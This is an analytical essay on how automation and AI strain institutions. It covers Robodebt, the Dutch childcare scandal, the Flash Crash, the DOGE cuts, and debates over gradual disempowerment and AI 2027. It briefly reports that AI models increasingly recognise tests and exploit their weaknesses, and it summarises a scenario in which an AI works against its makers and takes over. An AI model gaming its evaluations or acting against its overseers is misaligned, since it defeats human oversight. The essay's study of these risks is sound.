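Shortcuts that favor parents also produce errors. The tax office had once assumed that parents were lying, and the ministry then had no quick way to tell which ones were telling the truth. Early in the operation, the ministry assumed that its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it decided to believe parents who said they had never received one. NL Times (2026) reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that some 20,000 parents may have received compensation wrongly. The number is uncertain, but if it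 is right and each parent received at least the minimum of €30,000, the mistake cost at least €600 million.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2.32 pm a fund manager started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a report the two American market regulators published that September, the program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took.

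High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid holding large positions, so they quickly resold the contracts, often to one another. The reselling increased trading volume, and because the fund's program set its pace by volume, it sold faster. In one 14-second period, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Prices dropped as other buyers withdrew.

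At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover, because many firms had switched off their systems and the only prices available for some orders were placeholders that nobody expected to use. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, at its lowest. By 3 pm most prices were close to where they had been, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices.

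On 10 June, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved new circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading after a sharp price movement. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it would pause for five minutes.

The commission acted before people had agreed on the cause. Its own report came three months later, and the exchange's owner disputed the report's emphasis on the fund manager. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader whose fake orders had added to the pressure that day. A pause gives people time to look at what is happening, so it is useful whichever explanation is right.

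In 2013 regulators replaced the first version of the repair with limits on how far a share's price could move. On 24 August 2015 those limits triggered almost 1,300 pauses, which made some funds harder to price. In March 2020 separate market-wide breakers stopped trading on four days as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. AI may test the breakers again. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading firms using similar AI systems could take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis.

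### Why the market was quicker to repair

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software did | Calculated debts from averaged income | Chose which claims staff should review | Bought and sold at high speed |
| Missing check | An officer who confirmed earnings | A rule or court that limited repayment | A pause on individual shares |
| From harm to public exposure | About three months after full launch | At least six years | Seconds |
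| From exposure to the end of the practice | Almost three years | About a year | Minutes |
| Repair | Refunds from 2020, final settlement in 2025 | Compensation due to finish in 2027 | Cancelled trades, new rules in five weeks |

Robodebt lasted even though its harm was in the newspapers within three months. The legal advice stayed hidden. Each recipient also saw only their own letter, which didn't explain the sum, so it was hard to show that one method had produced all the errors. An error in a share price is easier to spot because the price is public, and everyone can see at once that $100,000 is wrong. The number an agency watches most closely may even improve as things go wrong, since an agency whose system invents debts will record a rise in debts found.

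The victims also had different amounts of power. Banks and funds that lost money in the crash had lawyers and regular contact with regulators. A welfare recipient disputing a debt of a few thousand dollars was much less likely to reach a federal court, and the two cases that stopped Robodebt came only in 2019.

The most important difference may be that the Chicago exchange's safeguard stopped trading without anyone having to give permission or admit a mistake. In Australia, the people who could stop the scheme had promised the savings and would have had to accept that it was unlawful. An agency could copy the exchange by deciding in advance that a system stops sending demands if, for example, officers checking a random sample find that more than 5 percent are wrong. With 20,000 letters a week, a weekly sample of 400 would have detected an error rate like Robodebt's almost immediately.

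The comparison makes the market look a little better than it should, because a crash that reverses in half an hour leaves much less to repair than two years of poverty, which nobody could have undone by cancelling a trade.

None of the three cases was a sudden catastrophic failure. The market briefly stopped working, but this did little lasting damage. The two welfare agencies did severe damage but continued to pay benefits to most people. Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen failed to protect the people who were wrongly accused, and a count of agencies that shut down would not capture that failure.

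### The American agency cuts of 2025

The United States cut its federal agencies in 2025 faster than at any time in decades, which makes it a natural case for studying how AI affects people who dismantle institutions. By the government's count, about 317,000 federal employees left that year and 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit associated with the businessman Elon Musk, drove many of the cuts.

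AI has no significant role in the main documents behind the 2025 US federal staff cuts. President Trump's order of 20 January created DOGE to modernise government technology. The email that offered staff pay until September if they resigned cited a return to the office and higher performance standards. An order of 11 February told agencies to plan large-scale layoffs and to hire no more than one person for every four who left. None of these measures required AI. Officials may still have been more willing to cut staff because they expected software to take over the work, but the orders don't give this as a reason.

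AI did help choose some targets for cuts. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained and published the code of a program that a DOGE engineer wrote to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. The program used a language model to judge, from roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, whether the department could do without it. It got basic facts wrong, valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its staff had reviewed the decisions before cancelling anything. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the contracts the program flagged had been cancelled, which is evidence that it influenced decisions, though these contracts were a tiny part of the year's cuts.

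What happened next depended on how quickly somebody powerful noticed. In February the government dismissed several hundred employees of the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, and within days it was trying to get most of them back. Foreign aid had no such quick reversal. The government froze most of it in January, and by 10 March the secretary of state had announced the cancellation of 83 percent of the aid agency's programmes. Other donors could not take over clinics at seven weeks' notice. Estimates of the deaths that will follow come from models and vary widely. Even so, the aid cuts, which required hardly any AI, are closer to a sudden catastrophic failure than anything else here.

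### Cheap text and the people who have to read it

Courts, journals and government agencies must read what people send them, and they have long relied on the effort of writing to limit the amount. Automation weakened that limit before modern AI. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student who used software to invent names. The commission still completed its procedure and made its decision, but the consultation could no longer show what the public thought.

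Language models made convincing text as easy to produce as crude copies had been. *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine, stopped accepting new stories on 20 February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written ones in less than three weeks, alongside roughly 700 real ones. It reopened the following month with better filters, and its editor continued to read submissions. The magazine is a small institution, but its case shows an unusually clear sequence of sudden overload, complete stop and quick recovery.

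In science, it is harder to tell how much of the growth in papers is due to AI. Researchers led by Tulsi Suchak (2025) counted papers that used a large public survey of Americans' health to link one factor, such as a vitamin, to one disease. They found about four a year between 2014 and 2021, but 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024. AI writing tools are a likely reason, although companies were selling ready-made papers before those tools existed. The number of papers also doesn't show whether referees coped. The main online archive for computer science preprints changed its practice in late 2025, when its moderators stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review.

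Lawyers have cited court decisions that don't exist in hundreds of cases around the world, according to a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which passed 500 entries in the autumn of 2025. Judges have responded with fines and disclosure rules. The problem is growing and wastes time, but the known cases are few compared with the several hundred thousand civil cases that American federal courts alone receive each year. The database includes only the false citations that somebody caught, and it can't show whether courts have become slower, which would require figures on how long litigants wait.

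Most of these institutions responded by requiring something that software can't easily supply, such as a previous review or a named person who risks a fine. That protects the reader but makes entry harder for honest newcomers, who have no reputation yet. A benefits office has less freedom to do this because it can't refuse claims for a month while it improves its filters.

### Use has spread faster than measurable effects

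Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, but very unevenly. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent. The pressure AI puts on institutions therefore varies widely between countries.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks, and the share that used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to nearly 10 percent two years later. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and the share jumped to about 18 percent, mostly because of the new wording. Neither version of the question measures how much a firm relies on AI, so an accountant who uses it to tidy up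 emails counts the same as an insurer that uses it to settle claims automatically.

The first effects on jobs that may be due to AI appear among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare workers in the same firms. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Later versions of the study found a larger gap. Employment of experienced workers in the most exposed occupations did not fall.

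Critics point out that technology companies overhired during the pandemic and that interest rates rose in 2022, which hurt the same young programmers. Comparing workers within the same firm partly answers that objection, but a firm under financial pressure may also stop hiring beginners before it lays anyone off.

If the finding is right, it matters beyond the people who can't find work. The engineers' licensing board's shortage of experienced people would begin with a fall in junior hiring while senior employment held steady. But the early figures would look the same if firms resumed hiring in 2028 and the gap closed.

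### How long the law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits, were due to apply in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, so the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the first of these duties now apply from December 2027. That is more than six and a half years after the proposal, long enough for an agency to buy a system, use it and replace it twice.

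New York was quicker with a narrower law. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027, about 19 months after the vote. The law applies to companies that build the most powerful models, so it would not cover a benefits office that misuses a simple one.

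After Australia's Robodebt scandal, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (July 2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under the framework, people affected would have a clear way to seek a review, agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The report also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. The government opened a public consultation on the framework sixteen months later, in November 2024.

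Some of the commission's smaller proposals would probably have shortened Robodebt more than a new law on automation would have. Officials would have to attach legal advice to budget proposals and could not leave unwelcome legal opinions in draft indefinitely. Tribunals would publish important decisions. Frontline staff, who were the first to see what was going wrong, would have a way to report it.

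American regulators needed only five weeks to respond to the Flash Crash because they already had authority over the exchanges and a rule they could extend. Lawmakers are often still deciding who should have authority over AI. Companies have partly filled the gap. In 2025, twelve published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most such measures are voluntary, so a company can adopt or abandon one within a week, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn any of them into law.

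### Institutions that rely on AI much more

All this evidence comes from institutions in which people still did most of the work. When Robodebt's website proved inadequate, the agency could hire temporary staff because many people in Australia knew how to process a benefits claim. The Dutch government could assign officials to 69,000 files. After 20 years in which software handled nearly all claims, people with those skills might not exist, and the same error could be much harder to repair. Better software might also have avoided the error, since a modern language model can readily explain why annual income is a poor guide to income in a particular fortnight. Nobody has observed a national benefits agency that depends so heavily on software, so there is little direct evidence for either possibility.

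Testing may be less useful than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues find that AI models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit weaknesses in the test. An agency could therefore approve a system based on behaviour that changes once the system handles real claims, a risk it would not face with a simple calculation such as division.

Some failures also produce no complaints. Robodebt's victims received a letter, and Dutch parents noticed when their benefits stopped. But if a system wrongly tells people that they don't qualify, or ranks their applications so low that no caseworker opens them, they may never learn that they were entitled to anything. To find these people, researchers would have to check a random sample of refusals and abandoned claims. The harshest Dutch policy began in 2012, eight years before the first parliamentary findings. With the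 same delay, the public would learn in 2033 about a mistake that an agency began making in 2025.

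## The argument that AI will erode institutions slowly

The Australian and Dutch welfare scandals ended because claimants, journalists and courts could still force a government to stop. Several scholars argue that AI will gradually weaken that kind of pressure. In one version, institutions keep running but no longer serve people. In another, they lose so much resilience that they collapse after a shock they could once have absorbed. These arguments rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

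### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the question of why institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are the obvious reasons. The paper gives more weight to the fact that governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Its argument has six steps:

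1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thought.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of that work.
3. Competition will push companies and states to use the substitute, even if their leaders would prefer not to.
4. As these systems come to need people less, they will follow other incentives, such as profit or military strength, even where these harm people.
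5. The economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to correct one another, because all three face the same pressure.
6. People will therefore lose influence over all of them, perhaps permanently.

None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone or to become suddenly more capable, as in rapid-takeoff scenarios. A company that replaces its purchasing staff with software is only trying to cut costs. It also avoids the minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that apply to human employees.

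The fifth step matters because most people expect the state to restrain companies, and voters to restrain the state. The paper argues that these systems can also influence each other in harmful ways, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Replacing police and soldiers with obedient machines would remove another check, people's ability to refuse orders, as Soviet units did in 1991 when told to storm the Russian parliament.

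The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less say. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools than before for making and sharing art but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

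Both outcomes would be gradual transformations that end badly, and neither requires an institution to stop working. Past regimes depended on their people, so those that neglected them too badly eventually collapsed. If AI removes that dependence, a government could neglect its people indefinitely without collapsing.

### From tax revenue to political representation

The paper's clearest example of how one loss of influence leads to another begins with a hypothetical government that raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on workers and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. If half the workers went on strike for three months, the government would lose about $10 billion.

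AI then takes over most paid work. Wages fall, profits rise, and the government makes up the lost revenue by taxing AI companies. It pays every citizen a monthly income, so people may be no poorer. But workers now supply only $15 billion of the revenue, and the same strike would cost less than $2 billion.

Schools and clinics no longer pay for themselves by producing future taxpayers. When voters disagree with the companies that supply the other $85 billion, ministers have more reason to side with the companies. Redistribution solves the economic problem here, but only by making citizens more dependent on the government for their income, which gives ministers leverage over them. If ministers then relax the limits on automation, more work moves to AI and the next strike has even less effect.

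These figures are invented, but rentier states already get much of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people. The paper points to these states, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. In a 2011 study of countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The comparison with rentier states therefore suggests more danger for countries where citizens already have little power.

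Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work and depend heavily on the state, yet governments in rich democracies court their votes. A defender could reply that pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to retire. Even so, their influence shows that people can keep political power long after they stop being economically useful.

### Would obedient AI protect people?

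Some AI safety researchers doubt that people would lose influence if AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their users wanted. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this objection in a 2025 comment on the paper. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align individual systems at little extra cost, and he worried more about a few people using AI to seize power. Such doubts rest on the idea that people with loyal and very capable AI advisers would see their influence slipping and act to protect it.

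Kulveit replied to objections of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complained that people keep shifting the hard part of the problem to another system. When asked about the economy, they trust the state to redistribute income, then trust some other system to keep the state accountable. Others leave the whole problem for future AI to solve.

Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough to protect people from losing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

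The two sides differ mainly over whether votes and property rights remain effective once the people who hold them are no longer needed. A loyal AI assistant could show a claimant how a new benefit formula shortchanges her, but it could not restore her ability to strike. If elections still decided who governed, though, millions of well-advised voters might not need to strike. The paper partly accepts this by recommending the development of AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. The critics' case is strongest in countries where citizens get such delegates before they lose their economic leverage.

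### Small harms and a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects slow erosion to sudden failure. An existential risk threatens human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them.

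An accumulative risk builds up as different AI systems do limited damage in different parts of society, and the damage spreads through the connections between those parts. Each disruption makes the next one harder to repair, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Society may lose resilience over decades and then collapse within weeks. This resembles the models in which steady pressure pushes a system past a threshold.

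Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it almost impossible to hold a public debate based on shared facts. Criminals control networks of hijacked household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Plans for a universal basic income have fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

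An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too distrustful to follow official instructions. Errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows how separate harms could combine, but its trigger is too large to test the theory that a modest shock can destroy a weakened society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A better test would keep the shock the same and change only the society's resilience. Suppose a storm cuts power to a city whose hospitals have fuel for five days. If engineers restore the supply in three days, the hospitals keep running. If the power company has replaced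 most of its engineers with software that also needs electricity, repairs after the same storm might take eight days, and patients would die when the fuel ran out.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that the damage would be irreversible, since most supply chains and economies recovered within a few years.

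She also considers the objection that so many interacting harms would be impossible to track. She replies that the real world is this complicated, and that regulators should build networks to monitor it, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread between banks. But she does not estimate where the critical thresholds lie. Without those estimates, a regulator can't distinguish a society near collapse from one with many serious but manageable problems.

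### Damage from ordinary use

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI damages civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press when people use it as its designers intended. They define an institution as the shared norms of a field such as medicine or education, separate from the hospitals and schools that put those norms into practice. A newspaper could therefore publish more articles than ever while journalism as an institution declined.

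Hartzog and Silbey argue that such norms depend on practice, questioning and relationships. People become experts by doing difficult work under the supervision of other experts. Institutions correct their mistakes when somebody stops to question a decision, and people accept an institution's rules partly because of their relationships with others in it. They argue that AI takes over the practice, removes the pauses in which someone might object, and replaces some of the relationships. They conclude that an institution acquires a "half-life" as soon as it adopts AI, but they don't estimate how long it is. A half-life of five years would call for an emergency response, while one of a century would leave time for reform over several generations.

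In a review for Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, the legal scholar Paul Horwitz explains how this applies to courts, universities and the press. Courts owe people reasons that a human judge takes responsibility for, and a judge who adopts a machine's conclusion may not be able to give them. Universities may gain from faster research but lose the slow, social process through which students learn to investigate for themselves. The press faces a large volume of cheaply produced and false material, and reporters who use AI to keep up may weaken the practices that made readers trust them.

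Robodebt supports the claim about decisions, since it removed the officer who would have questioned an absurd debt, but it did not use modern AI. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the article but thinks its title should refer only to generative AI, since its criticisms concern current approaches. Hartzog and Silbey define their subject more broadly, to include facial recognition and automated content moderation. With a definition this broad, it is hard to believe that every system has the same effect, since software that finds a misplaced court file, for example, is unlikely to weaken a judge's reasoning.

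Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, objects that the article compares AI with idealised institutions. Many people facing eviction can't afford a lawyer, so for them the alternative to imperfect advice from a chatbot is no advice. Horwitz notes that Perlman's school has embraced AI and that Perlman used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help draft his response, but neither fact answers the objection. Both sides may be right, since each tenant could benefit from the chatbot while the court receives more filings than its judges can read carefully.

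Horwitz thinks the decline of civic institutions began before AI and that AI is speeding it up. As an example of the earlier decline, he cites the publisher of the New York Times, who failed in 2020 to resist a revolt by reporters against the editor of the separate opinion section. If he is right, a fall in public trust after courts or newspapers adopt AI would not show that AI had caused it.

Refusing a technology can also damage an institution. Horwitz recalls that New York's newspaper typesetters went on strike over automation, but the strike failed to stop the machines and helped put four newspapers out of business. Hartzog and Silbey show that institutions can adapt with the example of the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, which turned to preventing birth defects after the vaccine succeeded. They argue that AI weakens this ability by removing the moments when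 people reflect, disagree and decide to change course. Still, they close by warning that society will dissolve unless rules limit AI's spread, which leaves more room for recovery than the "death sentence" in their abstract.

### Resistance, and fear of what is coming

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the broader objection that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it. People in these scenarios mostly watch as they lose their jobs and influence, whereas real workers organise, as the Luddites did, and psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back. He expects politics to divide between groups whose income depends on AI and groups it has pushed aside.

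This criticism is mostly fair but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and names limiting feedback as an open research problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses protest but expects automated surveillance and policing to suppress it. Whether they would depends on timing, because a protest movement that forms while the police are still human has a much better chance than one that forms twenty years later.

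Jedlička also doubts that countries as different as the United States, China and the members of the European Union would all lose control in the same way. One answer, from Kulveit's group, is that countries that restrain AI may fall behind those that don't and come under pressure to follow. This is plausible for weapons but less convincing for courts or schools, where a country can pay to keep human judges and teachers without risking military defeat.

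Jedlička's most original idea is that expectations could cause an abrupt break before the technology does. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms society. He uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they believe this point is approaching. For example, voters might elect a government that bans training more powerful models, years before any model could do what they fear. Their belief that a singularity was approaching would then have helped prevent it. Chinese shoppers also acted on an expectation in 1988, when they emptied the stores over price reforms that had not yet begun.

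Expectations can also speed up the erosion. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes students and employers who stop investing in skills because they expect AI to replace workers. If enough young people avoid law school for this reason, law firms will run short of junior lawyers and have to buy AI software to do their work.

The social singularity is hard to identify, which weakens the concept. Jedlička says that the reaction must be powerful enough to redirect AI's development or governance, but a ban, a revolution and a strict licensing law might all qualify, and a parliament could pass a licensing law without any institutional break. He also declines to predict when such a reaction would come or which side would win. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them, so his argument is better evidence that the decline won't be smooth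 than that it won't be slow.

### What would show that erosion is happening

An institution's growing use of AI does not by itself show that people are losing influence over it. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would be useful, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has settled how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. A more direct test would be whether people can still get things from an institution that it would prefer not to give them.

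| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People lose influence as institutions stop needing them | Governments respond less to voters as workers pay a smaller share of taxes | Voters still win costly measures that AI companies oppose |
| Small harms reduce resilience | Outages of similar size last longer and spread further each year | Recovery gets faster as AI use grows |
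| Ordinary use destroys expertise and judgement | Staff get worse at their work without AI and question fewer decisions | Skills and successful appeals hold up after years of AI use |

Some baselines for the first claim already exist. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy. In the 2024 fiscal year, about half of US federal revenue came from individual income tax, roughly a third from payroll taxes, and about a tenth from corporate income tax, so the government still depends heavily on people who work. But in a simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so healthy wages would not rule out later trouble.

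Average citizens' political influence is harder to measure, and it may have been low before AI. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed American policies from 1981 to 2002 with public opinion. Once they accounted for the views of the rich and of organised interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on most policies, so average citizens often get what they want. Repeating the study in countries with different levels of automation could show whether AI affects average citizens' influence.

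Researchers have begun to measure the loss of expertise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show whether the doctors would regain their skill with practice.

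Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which measured individual dependence on AI in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as letting the model decide how to handle a relationship. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the potential for such harm became more common over time, and users tended to rate these conversations favourably. Complaints eventually exposed Robodebt, but they would be a poor way to detect this problem because people who welcome such help are unlikely to complain about it. A benefits office could instead plant mistakes in some of the AI recommendations its caseworkers review and record how many they catch each year.

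## The dispute over how fast AI will press on institutions

Erosion that takes decades leaves people time to notice and respond. Two widely read accounts of AI's future, both published in April 2025, disagree about whether institutions will have that time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and officials have weeks to decide what to do about systems far more capable than people.

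### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, which produces a better model, innovation, which turns the model into a product, and diffusion, in which people start using the product. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption, when people learn to use the product, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to suit it. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early.

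Caution about safety causes some of the delay. The 2025 essay cites a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test the next product for longer.

Organisations adapt even more slowly. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan add the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

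Some products also need real-world use to improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which improve by encountering problems on real roads. Developers have to wait for that experience to accumulate, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Narayanan's group at Princeton has tried to measure why employers hesitate. Over about two years of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an AI agent decides 70 percent of benefit claims correctly. If it always gets the same simple kinds of claim right, an office can safely give it those claims, but if it fails unpredictably on three in ten claims of every kind, staff have to check them all.

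Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made that third ten times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.4 times faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan's view does not assume that AI will stop improving. They say that a breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it, nor should a disappointing model persuade anyone of it. The view is therefore hard to test by watching AI itself, and the evidence has to come from workplaces and public offices.

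Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replied that doctors, lawyers and others in supposedly cautious professions were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Such adoption is quick but shallow, since a doctor who consults a chatbot doesn't change any hospital procedure. But it means an institution can come to depend on AI before anyone in charge has decided that it should. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow change can still be of a new kind, and institutions may have no experience that helps them with it.

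### The case for months

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of an AI system that programs better than its best engineers, which makes its research on algorithms about four times faster. By September a successor is making about a year's worth of such progress every week. In October a leak reveals evidence that this successor is working against its makers. A small committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using it, while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

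In one ending, the committee carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and regains control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. Congress and the courts have little influence on the choice because the committee makes it within weeks and largely in secret.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly predicts that the laboratories' effective workforces will grow within a year or two from several thousand people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI agents.

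A larger workforce does not guarantee explosive growth. Better AI can do more research, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose AI's research ability first takes 12 months to double, and each doubling doubles the effective workforce. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. In theory, unlimited doublings would fit into four years. If every doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

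This calculation leaves out computer chips. Agents that think of ten times as many experiments still have to wait for machines to run them. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such friction will make progress more linear than exponential. Even so, it predicts socially destabilising changes within a few years.

Economists have begun to study the question more formally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduces a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists. They use a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research to examine whether to expect an acceleration, which *AI 2027* takes as its starting point.

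### How AI 2027 has fared so far

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* with what had happened. It estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would come after about three.

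An extra year would be valuable to a parliament, but the main claim remains untested because the acceleration that overwhelms the government is forecast for 2027. The grades are also weak evidence about institutions. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter calls its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but reports that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. Accurate forecasts of AI's capabilities therefore don't guarantee accurate forecasts of how people will use it.

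*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out views about the near future that the two camps share. Both expect AI to behave mostly like other tools until strong artificial general intelligence exists. They also expect it to keep failing at some routine tasks, even after it has mastered the existing benchmarks, and to remain unsuitable for work that demands very high assurance until at least the end of 2029. They disagree about how soon strong artificial general intelligence will arrive.

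### Inside the laboratories

Most figures on automated AI research come from the companies that do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In a survey of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was that AI let them produce four times as much, and the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

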